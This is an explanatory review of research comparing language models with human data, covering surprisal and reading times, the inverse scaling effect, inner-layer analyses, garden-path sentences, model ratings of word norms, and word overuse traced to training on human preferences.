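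Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of processing a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. In Levy's version, a reader assigns probabilities to several interpretations of the sentence, and each new word shifts them. The word's surprisal equals the size of that shift, measured as the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones. For example, if a word rules out interpretations that together had half the probability, the probabilities of the remaining ones double. The divergence is then 1 bit, which is also the surprisal of a word with a probability of one half.

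Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that, because of the logarithm, the difference between probabilities of 0.0099 and 0.0001 should matter as much to a reader as the difference between 0.99 and 0.01. Both are a factor of 99. A cloze study with a hundred participants cannot measure the first difference, which is a large part of why psycholinguists now often take their probabilities from language models.

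Researchers measure effort in several ways. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word, and a computer times the presses. Eye-tracking records how long the eyes rest on a word, for instance before they first leave it. In the Maze task, people choose which of two words plausibly continues the sentence, which takes longer but makes them process each word more fully before moving on. The N400 is a negative swing in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. It is weaker for predictable words. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) uses 15 datasets that together cover all four measures.

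To test a model, researchers fit a formula such as this one to the measurements:

effort(wₜ) = a + b·S(wₜ) + c·S(wₜ₋₁) + d·length(wₜ) + e·frequency(wₜ) + …

The surprisal of the preceding word is there because its difficulty often spills over into the time spent on the current one. The researchers then remove S(wₜ), fit the formula again and calculate

ΔLL = LL(with surprisal) − LL(without surprisal)

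where LL is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of how probable the measurements are under the fitted formula. The larger the difference, the more surprisal adds to what length and frequency already predict. Nair and Oh found a log-likelihood gain of about 92 from raw cloze probabilities and about 150 from the same probabilities converted to surprisal, which supports the logarithm.

Because the fitting procedure chooses b, doubling all of a model's surprisals would not change its score. ΔLL therefore tests whether a model's surprisal rises and falls with human effort, but not whether the predicted slowdowns would be the right size on a new kind of sentence.

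### Larger models predict reading times worse

Until about 2020, models that predicted text better also tended to predict reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite in 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, each step up in size made the fit to both datasets worse.

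In May 2025, the maintainers of the Natural Stories Corpus, the first of these datasets, announced that the self-paced reading times in its original release were off by one word. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, ask what researchers had learned from surprisal's success on this corpus if the times belonged to the neighbouring words. Spillover may partly explain why surprisal still predicted the times, but that success shows that a good fit is weak evidence about what happens at a particular word. The size effect does not depend on this corpus, since it also appeared in the eye-tracking data.

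Most of the worsening came from nouns and adjectives, which people read more slowly than the large models' surprisal predicted. People also read names more slowly than predicted. An obscure politician's full name may appear hundreds of times in a large model's training text, so the surname has almost no surprisal after the first name, but most readers have never heard of the person. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) traced much of the effect to the amount of training text. Most models of contemporary size fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, and the fit got worse with further training. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) found the same effect in models whose training text had been filtered to exclude overlap with the test passages, so that overlap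 is not the cause. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same pattern in brain scans.

Making a model larger can therefore bring its predictions closer to the words people supply while making it worse at predicting how long people take to read them. "More human-like" has no single meaning, even for predicting one word. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it, and that large models' predictions follow these statistics less closely. This would explain both results.

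They tested this on eye-tracking data for 55 short English passages. Surprisal calculated only from a word's frequency, or only from the one word before it, correlated more strongly with most reading times than surprisal from longer sequences did. They then followed ten Pythia models through training. The models' surprisal generally correlated best with reading times at the stage when it also correlated best with these simple statistics. Both correlations then fell.

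Timing makes the idea plausible. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need over 100 milliseconds to prepare a movement. Michaelov and Levy calculate that the eyes commit to leaving a word no later than about 450 milliseconds after they landed on the word before it. The N400 to that earlier word lasts from about 300 to 500 milliseconds, so by then the reader may not yet have fitted the earlier word's meaning into the sentence. Someone completing a sentence has no such deadline and can use all of its context. The account requires only that the wider context adds little to these fast measures in ordinary text, not that readers ignore it.

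In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five models of different sizes on the same 30 billion tokens and tested them on eye-tracking data for three kinds of Chinese text. Surprisal improved predictions of reading times for all three, although two earlier studies had found no reliable effect in Mandarin. The table gives the improvement in log-likelihood for the total time spent on a word, averaged over the later part of training.

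| Text | 14M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

(The rows can't be compared with each other, because the datasets contain very different numbers of measurements.)

Larger models did better on the novel, but beyond a certain size they did worse on the news reports and encyclopedia passages. Models that more closely resembled short-sequence statistics fit those two kinds of text better, but this resemblance did not explain the results for the novel. Because there was only one dataset for each kind of text, it isn't clear whether the genre, the readers or something else makes the difference. A claim that large models are worse models of reading now needs evidence from more than one corpus.

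### Better predictions from the inner layers

Kuribayashi and colleagues object that nearly all of this research looks only at a model's final output. They calculated surprisal from the inner layers of 21 models, the largest with 66 billion parameters, using a technique called the logit lens:

p(w | context, layer l) = softmax(LayerNorm(hₗ) · W)

Here hₗ is the vector at layer l, LayerNorm is a rescaling step, W is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last vector into a score for each token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The method treats an inner layer as the last one and skips the layers in between. Since vectors at different depths may have different formats, the researchers also used a "tuned lens", which first applies an adjustment trained for that layer.

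The inner layers often predicted reading much better than the last ones. On one set of self-paced reading times, the average ΔLL, multiplied by 1,000, was 24.5 for the first fifth of the layers and 1.8 for the last fifth. When the researchers used each model's best layer, larger models generally did at least as well as smaller ones. For slower measures, later layers tended to predict better. On one Maze dataset, the improvement rose from 4.7 for the first fifth to 83.2 for the last, and later layers also generally predicted the N400 better. This may explain why earlier studies found that small models were better at predicting reading times and large ones at predicting brain responses.

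Choosing the best layer after seeing the human data favours large models, because they have more layers. The researchers checked how common good layers were and found that typically around 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best final-layer result in its family, though the share was often lower with the tuned lens. Even so, larger models still did worse on Maze times for the Natural Stories and, among multilingual models, in several languages.

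The surprisal from early layers resembled surprisal based on just the preceding word, which fits Michaelov and Levy's account. The study shows that the poor fit of a large model's final output is not enough to conclude that nothing inside the model is reader-like. The parallel between early layers and fast responses is suggestive, but it rests on matching one set of numbers with another. The pattern was no longer clear when the researchers added less common measures, such as the time readers spent on a word when they returned to it.

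### Why model probabilities beat people's own guesses

A language model can predict reading times better than people's guesses at the next word, known as cloze data. Nair and Oh compared the two on six measures of reading, using probabilities from GPT-2 small. On four measures, adding GPT-2's surprisal improved predictions based on cloze data, but adding cloze data did not improve predictions based on GPT-2's surprisal. The other two measures, both from self-paced reading, showed no significant difference.

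To find out where GPT-2's advantage came from, the researchers limited the model in three separate ways. In one test, they drew only as many words from GPT-2 as there were human answers and counted them as if they were participants' answers. In another, they sorted its vocabulary into clusters of related tokens and gave each word the probability of its whole cluster, so that *couch* and *sofa* had the same probability. In the third, they kept the model's probabilities only for common tokens and gave all the others the same tiny value. Each change made the predictions of reading times significantly worse.

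When the number of answers was matched, GPT-2 no longer predicted reading effort better than the cloze data did. Much of its advantage therefore came from having exact probabilities, while the human norms had only 40 to 90 answers. A cloze study with many more participants might close the gap, but the task would still differ from reading because people complete the sentences without time pressure and have to produce a word.

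Nair and Oh also ask whether GPT-2's probabilities predict reading times because the model predicts words the way readers do. Nobody has yet established that readers' expectations distinguish between *couch* and *sofa*, or between two rare words, as finely as GPT-2 does. If they don't, the probabilities may predict reading times for some other reason.

### Garden-path sentences

A garden-path sentence leads readers to an interpretation that a later word forces them to give up. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most people first understand that the girl gave the lamb some food. At *remained* they have to start again, because someone fed the lamb to the girl. They read that word and the next words much more slowly than in a version that begins "The girl who was fed the lamb". Language models' surprisal rises at such points, but it predicts only a small fraction of the slowdown.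 Several researchers have concluded that people must do something beyond updating probabilities, such as stopping to rebuild the sentence.

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any language model could produce surprisals of the right size. They trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences so that the reading times calculated from its surprisal moved closer to people's, then tested it on sentences with different verbs. The table gives the share of the human slowdown that GPT-2 small predicted on the word after *remained*.

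| Ambiguous sentence | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained … | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained … | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained … | 15% | 73% |

After training on the first type alone, the model predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds for the second type, up from 9.6, so it had not just memorised the training sentences. Its predictions of reading times for ordinary text also improved, but it became worse at predicting the text itself. Its perplexity on the Natural Stories, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose from 53 to 80.

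The method could not imitate every kind of difficulty. People take longer to read *attacked* in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator". The usual explanation is that the reader has to reach back past *the senator* to recover *the reporter* from memory. Similar training on these sentences captured at most 22% of the difference in reading time and mostly made predictions for ordinary text worse.

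The result weakens the argument that existing models' failures show surprisal theory to be false. It is much weaker evidence that people process sentences as the theory describes, because the researchers both trained and tested the model on human reading times. A reader who stops and reinterprets the sentence could show the same delays. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that if a model can be trained to fit almost any pattern of reading times, no pattern could count against the theory. They suggest restricting the training methods and texts allowed, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing interpretations and their probabilities.

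### Similar probabilities by different routes

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues examined how three models of similar size reach their predictions. They used the same 3,085 sentence openings as Jacobs and Grobol. GPT-2 small and the 160-million-parameter Pythia predict the next token from the text before it. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides, so the researchers added a blank to the end of each opening for it to fill. All three models' final probabilities correlated with people's completions, most strongly for Pythia, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Pythia's and GPT-2's final probabilities correlated with each other at 0.92.

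The logit lens showed that the models reached these similar results in very different ways. In Pythia, the probability of the words people had supplied rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 and RoBERTa it changed abruptly at the end. Using openings from another set of norms, the researchers also counted how many of each layer's ten most likely tokens were real words. Pythia's early layers produced mostly strings of brackets and symbols, and the share of words then rose and levelled off. RoBERTa produced many words in its early layers, few in the middle layers and many again later. GPT-2's share was fairly high throughout, except for a dip just before the last layer.

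Some of this contrast may come from the logit lens, which reads every layer in the format of the last one. Pythia, unlike the other two models, uses separate matrices for turning tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, and the researchers think this accounts for its early gibberish. The layers that produce strings of brackets may therefore contain information about words that the lens can't read. The tuned lens would have been a useful check.

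Still, the abrupt change in GPT-2 and RoBERTa does not depend on that difference, and RoBERTa learned from a different task. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that psycholinguists should stop treating surprisal from different models as interchangeable and should say which features of a model they consider relevant to human reading. GPT-2 and Pythia agree closely even though their layers behave very differently, so a correlation of 0.45 with people's completions cannot show which model, if either, processes text as a reader does.

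## Rating words for feeling, concreteness and the senses

To rate words, people answer questions such as how strongly they experience a lemon by tasting, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 5. A word's published score is the average of people's ratings. Researchers ask a model the same questions and correlate its ratings with these averages, one scale at a time.

Most comparisons use two sets of English norms, the Glasgow norms and the Lancaster norms. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes both in detail. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people from the University of Glasgow community, with an average age of about 22, rated 5,553 words on nine scales. These include valence (how good or bad the thing is), arousal (how exciting or calming the word is), dominance (how much in control it makes a person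 feel), concreteness, and imageability (how easy the thing is to imagine). For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people recruited online rated almost 40,000 words for six senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body, such as hunger), and for actions with five parts of the body.

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, a paper for the GEM workshop on evaluating generated text, gave eight models seven of the Glasgow scales and the six Lancaster senses. Instead of taking the single number a model answered with, they multiplied each number on the scale by the model's probability for it and added up the results. A model that gives 6 a probability of 70% and 7 a probability of 30% therefore has a rating of 6.3. Here are three of their items:

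| Word and scale | People | A smaller model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| *bicycle*, concreteness (1–7) | 6.81 | 4.73 (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 7.00 |
| *bid*, concreteness (1–7) | 3.42 | 4.50 (Llama 3.2, 3B) | 2.96 |
| *lemon*, taste (0–5) | 4.45 | 0.01 (Gemma 2, 9B) | 4.49 |

The small Llama model rates *bicycle* and *bid* almost the same, while GPT-4o rates them further apart than people do. Gemma's absurd-looking rating for *lemon* may be due to the prompt, which asked "to what extent do you experience" the word by tasting, something a language model can't do. When Xu and colleagues used this wording, the model kept replying that it had no body, so they asked about "human beings" instead. Conde and colleagues found much lower agreement on the senses than on the Glasgow scales. Their wording may explain part of that difference but not all of it, since GPT-4o received the same question and still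 gave *lemon* almost exactly the human score.

### Agreement on 18 scales

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, on seven Glasgow scales and all eleven Lancaster scales. For the Lancaster scales, they used the 4,442 words that appear in both sets of norms. They ran each model four times at a temperature of 0, averaged its ratings and calculated rank correlations with the average human ratings. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives some figures for the OpenAI models that the later version leaves out, so the table uses figures from both. The table's last column shows how well the Glasgow ratings agree with another set of human ratings on the same scale.

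| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Other human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Imageability | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Vision | 0.27 | 0.76 | – |
| Foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 | – |

On these five Glasgow scales, GPT-4 matched the norms about as well as other human ratings did. Its 0.64 for arousal is well below its 0.93 for valence, but two groups of people agree no better on arousal. The study has no such human comparison for the Lancaster norms, because raters in the closest human datasets answered different questions, such as how easy a thing is to grasp.

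The models' ratings matched people's less closely on the sensory scales than on the non-sensory ones, and least closely on the motor scales, which cover bodily action. In the earlier version, GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for the non-sensory scales and 0.57 for the sensory and motor scales together. GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35. The later version compares the two groups with a rank test, which in effect pairs each of the seven non-sensory scales with each of the eleven sensory and motor scales. The non-sensory scale had the higher correlation in 65 of the 77 pairs for GPT-4, 67 for GPT-3.5, 76 for PaLM and all 77 for Gemini.

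Averages hide how much people differ, so Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of a model with individual people. The next table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that a model and a person agreed less than two people did.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory (7) | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Body parts (5) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

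This test is fairly easy to pass, because a model that stays close to the group average can agree with individuals better than they agree with each other, as Qwen did by always answering *sand*. Even so, only GPT-4 passed it on any sensory or motor scale, and it failed on hearing and smell.

Comparing one scale at a time can also miss how the scales combine. *Pasta* and *roses* may both score high on smell, but people consider *pasta* much closer to *noodles*. To capture this, the researchers used representational similarity analysis. They treated a word's ratings within one domain as a vector, calculated the distance between every pair of words, and correlated each model's distances with each person's. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory scales, and about 0.21 lower for bodily action. For the two Google models, it was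 about 0.23 lower for the senses and 0.22 lower for action. The gap in bodily action is therefore more consistent, while the size of the sensory gap depends on the model and the method.

### What training on images changed

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. If images made the difference, the newer models should have improved most on scales related to vision. Xu and colleagues correlated people's ratings on each scale with their ratings for vision. The correlation was 0.69 for imageability and 0.62 for concreteness, but only 0.01 for taste and 0.02 for actions with the torso. These correlations accounted for about 70% of the variation across scales in how much GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5, and 26% for Gemini over PaLM.

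This fits the idea that images help, but the models in each pair also differ in ways their developers have not disclosed. GPT-3.5's 0.26 for imageability is also suspiciously low, because the same model reached 0.71 for concreteness, which is closely related to imageability in people's ratings. It may have misinterpreted the imageability instructions. If so, a model that followed them better would score higher, and the improvement could be wrongly credited to images.

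Other results also count against images as the main cause. Pictures convey little about taste, yet in the comparison with single people, GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement on taste by 2.79 standard deviations and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which works only with text, performed comparably to GPT-4. Conde and colleagues found that the three models in their set that accept images did no better on the vision scale than the others. Images may well help, but showing that would require training two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without.

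### Concreteness and iconicity

In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) tested a wider range of scales on simpler words. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1 use 21 scales to rate 695 words that children learn early, and averaged ten ratings per word. All four models' ratings had rank correlations above 0.82 with people's ratings on concreteness, imageability and how easily the human body can interact with a thing. The Llama models work only with text, which is another reason to doubt that imageability ratings require training on images.

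Agreement was poor on iconicity, which is how much a word's form resembles its meaning, as in the highly iconic *zigzag* but not *menu*. People in the original study said each word aloud before rating how well its sound fitted its meaning. A language model receives tokens, which carry no sound, so it has to rely on descriptions of pronunciation in its training text and on other words with similar spellings.

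All four models also scored below 0.45 on arousal, while GPT-4 scored 0.64 in the table above. The two studies used different human ratings. When Xu and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the arousal norms that Hagihara and Miyazawa used, its correlation was 0.43. How well a model appears to judge arousal therefore depends partly on which human ratings it is compared with.

Even on concreteness, the models missed distinctions that people make among grammatical words. People rated *in* and *more* as more concrete than *of* and *because*, while the models gave nearly all such words low ratings. On some scales, including taste, the models gave every grammatical word the same rating, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation for these words. Only 111 of the 695 words are grammatical, so the correlation over the whole list can be high even when the models' ratings of them don't match people's.

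### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation ignores where on the scale the ratings lie and how far they spread. Suppose people and two models rate the concreteness of five words from 1 to 7. These numbers are invented:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Model A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Model B | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |

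Both models' ratings correlate perfectly with people's, although Model A's are all a point too high and Model B's span only half the range of people's. A psychologist choosing words rated above 5.5 for an experiment would get one word from people's ratings, two from Model A's and none from Model B's.

GPT-4o mini shows a similar pattern with real data. Its ratings of how easily the body can interact with things had a rank correlation of 0.83 with people's ratings, but a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.39, which Hagihara and Miyazawa consider relatively large. They conclude that models often get the order of the words right but stretch or compress the scale.

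A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's on each of two scales even if the relation between the scales is wrong in the model's ratings. In the next example, also invented, people and a model rate four words from 1 to 7 for pleasantness and excitement.

| Word | People: pleasant | People: exciting | Model: pleasant | Model: exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *drizzle* | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
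| *explosion* | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| *pillow* | 6 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| *carnival* | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The model's ratings of words for pleasantness and for excitement each correlate with people's at 0.89, which most studies would report as a success. But the two scales have a correlation of 0.8 with each other in the model's ratings and 0 in people's. Anyone who used the model's ratings to study how feelings about words are organised would find a connection that isn't in people's ratings.

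Hagihara and Miyazawa tested a relation of this sort, between a word's ratings and the age at which children learn it. They used parents' reports to define this age as the month by which half of children are predicted to say the word. The models rated only the words' other features. People's ratings of how strongly a word is associated with babies had a correlation of −0.29 with age, meaning that children tend to learn words with stronger baby associations earlier. With GPT-4o's ratings, the correlation was −0.52. People's arousal ratings had almost no correlation with age (−0.03), but GPT-4o's had a correlation of −0.25 and GPT-4o mini's +0.25, so a researcher would draw opposite conclusions from the two models' ratings.

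Across all 21 scales, both OpenAI models exaggerated the links with age, while the two Llama models showed no significant exaggeration. Concreteness was not among the exaggerated features, as its correlation with age was −0.29 for people and −0.24 for GPT-4o.

The researchers point out that the fault may lie partly with the human norms, because noise in a set of ratings weakens its correlation with everything else. The usual formula is

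observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where a reliability of 1 means no noise. If −0.52 were the true correlation for association with babies, people's ratings would need a reliability of only (0.29 / 0.52)², or about 0.31, to bring it down to −0.29. Averages over many raters are normally much more reliable than that, so noise probably explains only part of the difference.

### Whether the models have already seen the ratings

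The Glasgow norms came out in 2019 and the Lancaster norms in 2020, and anyone can download them. Developers train language models on text from the internet, so the training data may include the published score for *lemon*. If so, a model could be partly reproducing that score when it rates the word, and its agreement with people would be weak evidence of what can be learned from ordinary text.

Researchers can check for such contamination by giving a model the beginning of a published data file and seeing whether it continues with the correct numbers, though a model that cannot do so may still have learned from the file. If the developers have published the training text, as those of OLMo 2 have, researchers can search it for the norms. The most reliable way to avoid contamination is to collect new human ratings after a model's training has ended, preferably on a scale nobody has used before.

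Xu and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with other human ratings, and GPT-4's correlation for valence was 0.88, close to its original 0.93. This shows that the results don't depend on one dataset or one wording. It doesn't rule out contamination, because the other ratings were public too. Conde and colleagues also relied on published norms, as did Hagihara and Miyazawa.

Still, the results make wholesale copying unlikely. The other ratings for valence and arousal come from the same dataset and cover the same words. A model that had memorised the dataset should do well on both, but GPT-4's correlation was 0.88 for valence and 0.43 for arousal. Hagihara and Miyazawa also gave models between 10% and 50% of the human ratings as examples and found no clear improvement on the remaining words, though this is weak evidence because examples in a prompt are not the same as training text.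 Contamination may have raised some of the high scores, especially on popular scales such as valence and concreteness, but it is a poor explanation for the low scores on the senses and bodily action, since seeing the published answers could only have helped.

### Two readings of the sensory gap

Xu and colleagues take their results as a sign that much of what people know about words requires a body. On this view, a person's concept of a flower combines its scent, the feel of its petals and the memory of picking one, while text conveys only what people choose to write about these things. The larger gap for bodily action fits this view. They also cite evidence that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. Language models also need vastly more text than anyone hears or reads in a lifetime. Connell and Lynott (2024) argue in *What can language models tell us about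 human cognition* that a model can offer insights into human thinking only if a person could plausibly learn, process and represent information the way it does. By that standard, a model that closed the gap by training on more text would still not be a good account of how people know what a lemon tastes like.

The other reading is that text or images could supply what is missing. People who have been blind from birth have knowledge of colours similar to that of sighted people, and they must have got much of it from language. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that GPT models' judgements of the similarity between two sensations correlated with people's in all six sensory datasets tested. The paper treats this as a lower bound on the perceptual information in language, since a better model might extract more. Xu and colleagues suggest that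 people may write less about movements than about colours or tastes. Their motor task also put the models at a disadvantage, because people saw a picture of the five body parts and the models got a written description.

At least for ratings, the second reading has gained support as models have improved. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, had 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, rate 751 nouns on 14 scales. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between two groups of people. Larger models generally did better. But the scales range from taste and touch to morality and time, so the average doesn't show whether the remaining gap is mainly sensory.

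The same models matched people far less closely when they weren't asked to rate words on a named scale. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns, asked for properties, situations or associations that came to mind, and sorted the answers into four kinds: sensory and motor content, emotions and inner states, social content, and purely verbal associations. For each word, they compared how often people and models gave each kind of answer. No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the correlation between two groups of people was estimated at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states.

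The human answers came from a German study, so translation may have lowered the match somewhat, but a second experiment with different words and categories produced a similar gap (0.33 against 0.91). The researchers used another language model to sort the answers, and checking three models' answers by hand barely changed the scores. Larger models were no closer to people on this task. A model can rate a word's emotion reasonably well and still mention emotion much less often than people do when it describes the word freely.

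## Vocabulary in longer texts and the effect of training on human preferences

Researchers compare essays and news articles by collecting many texts by people and many by a model, on the same topics if possible, and counting how often a word, phrase or grammatical construction appears in each set. They can't count identical answers because these texts, like image descriptions, vary too much.

### Measuring word choice in running text

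The simplest measure is a frequency ratio:

ratio(w) = model's uses of w per million words / people's uses of w per million words

The largest ratios usually belong to rare words, so they sound more dramatic than they are. If people use a phrase once per million words and a model uses it 100 times as often, it still appears only once every 10,000 words in the model's texts. The ratio is also unreliable when people hardly use the phrase. If it occurs once in all the human texts, a second occurrence would halve the ratio.

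Lexical diversity is how varied a text's vocabulary is. The simplest score divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so "the dog chased the cat" scores 4/5, or 0.8. Longer texts tend to score lower. A fuller description has six parts: the length of the text, the number of different words, how rarely words recur, how evenly the text uses its different words, how much those words differ from each other, and how far apart the repetitions are.

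When 240 people and four ChatGPT models wrote texts, the models' texts differed from people's on all six measures of vocabulary diversity. The two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most. GPT-4.5 used a more diverse vocabulary than the older models even though it wrote less, but this did not make it more like people. People's vocabulary diversity didn't vary with education or native language. These results are compatible with the models' uniform one-word answers, because a model can use a wide vocabulary within each text and still write much the same text every time.

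*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) compares many features of human and model texts at once. It covers five registers, which are varieties of language suited to a situation: everyday conversation, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, amateur fiction and BBC news. All the human texts date from before ChatGPT. The researchers gave seven open models a description of each situation, such as the topic and the speakers, but not the original text. They then measured every text on 67 features that the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988, including past-tense verbs, adjectives and word length.

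Each text thus becomes a list of 67 numbers. The researchers gave every pair of texts a similarity, which is 1 if the lists are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = average similarity among human texts + average similarity among model texts − 2 × average similarity between human and model texts

If the model writes like people, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the averages are instead 0.5 among people's texts, 0.6 among the model's texts and 0.45 between the two groups, the result is 0.5 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.2. Like Jensen-Shannon divergence, this measure penalises a model whose texts vary too little.

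Two samples of 600 human texts each rarely differed by more than about 0.0025. Every model's texts differed from human texts by more than this in every register, most of all in conversation. The Qwen models came closest to people in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, came closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little.

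In every register, all the models used longer words than people did. With a few exceptions in fiction, they also used more adjectives before nouns, more nouns made from verbs or adjectives, and fewer past-tense verbs. Their texts generally varied less than people's in four registers but more in conversation. Larger models were not consistently closer to people. Nieth and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions gives the models their own style. They cite earlier work in which a base version of Llama was much closer to human writing than the version with later training.

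### How learning from human feedback works

Learning from human feedback begins after pretraining. The developers have the model write two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developers typically train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

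An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. A newer method, Direct Preference Optimization, adjusts the language model from the raters' choices without a separate reward model, but it has the same goal. In both cases, if training worked perfectly, the odds that the model writes A instead of B would become

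new odds = old odds × [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)]^(1/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A value of 0.1 is common, which raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Suppose the model is equally likely to write two versions of a sentence, and 60% of raters prefer the first. The odds are 1.5, and 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, so the trained model would write the first version about 98% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the formula shows how a modest majority among raters can become near-uniformity in a model.

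### Tracing overused words to the raters

After ChatGPT's release, words such as *delve* and *intricate* suddenly became much more common in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether learning from human feedback makes models overuse such words. They cut 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 in half and had two versions of a small Llama model continue each first half. One was the base model, and the other, Llama Instruct, had received further training that included Direct Preference Optimization. After another model removed comments and other stray text, more than two million words remained from each version. The table shows some of the words that Instruct used much more than the base model did.

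| Word | Base, uses per million words | Instruct, uses per million words |
|---|---|---|
| *nuanced* | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| *firstly* | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| *reliance* | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| *underscore* (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| *radar* | 0.6 | 16.4 |

*Nuanced* became about 84 times as common, but the base model used it only about once in all its text (0.6 per million), so the exact ratio means little. *Radar* made the list by chance, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct used the word in its continuations. The list as a whole is more convincing, because it contains 28 of 32 words that earlier researchers had identified as typical of AI writing.

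This comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, because Instruct had also learned to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. Juzek and Ward therefore tested whether raters like these words. They had Llama Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, and discarded versions that were too long or too short or that contained any of 21 notorious AI words, including *delve*. They scored each of the remaining 8,710 versions by adding up, for all its words, the percentage by which Instruct used each word more than the base model did, then dividing the total by 1,000. From these versions they chose 30 pairs on the same topic and of nearly the same length. The higher-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the lower-scoring ones 1.7.

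They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and asked which version they preferred. Nearly half of the participants failed attention checks, answered too quickly or completed too few items. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of the suspect words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward overstate the evidence when they call this preference highly significant. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also ran a regression that allows for this, but the significance test they report for it compares 52.4% with zero instead of with the 50% expected by chance. The regression figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the preference about 1.5 standard errors above 50%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large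 about one time in eight.

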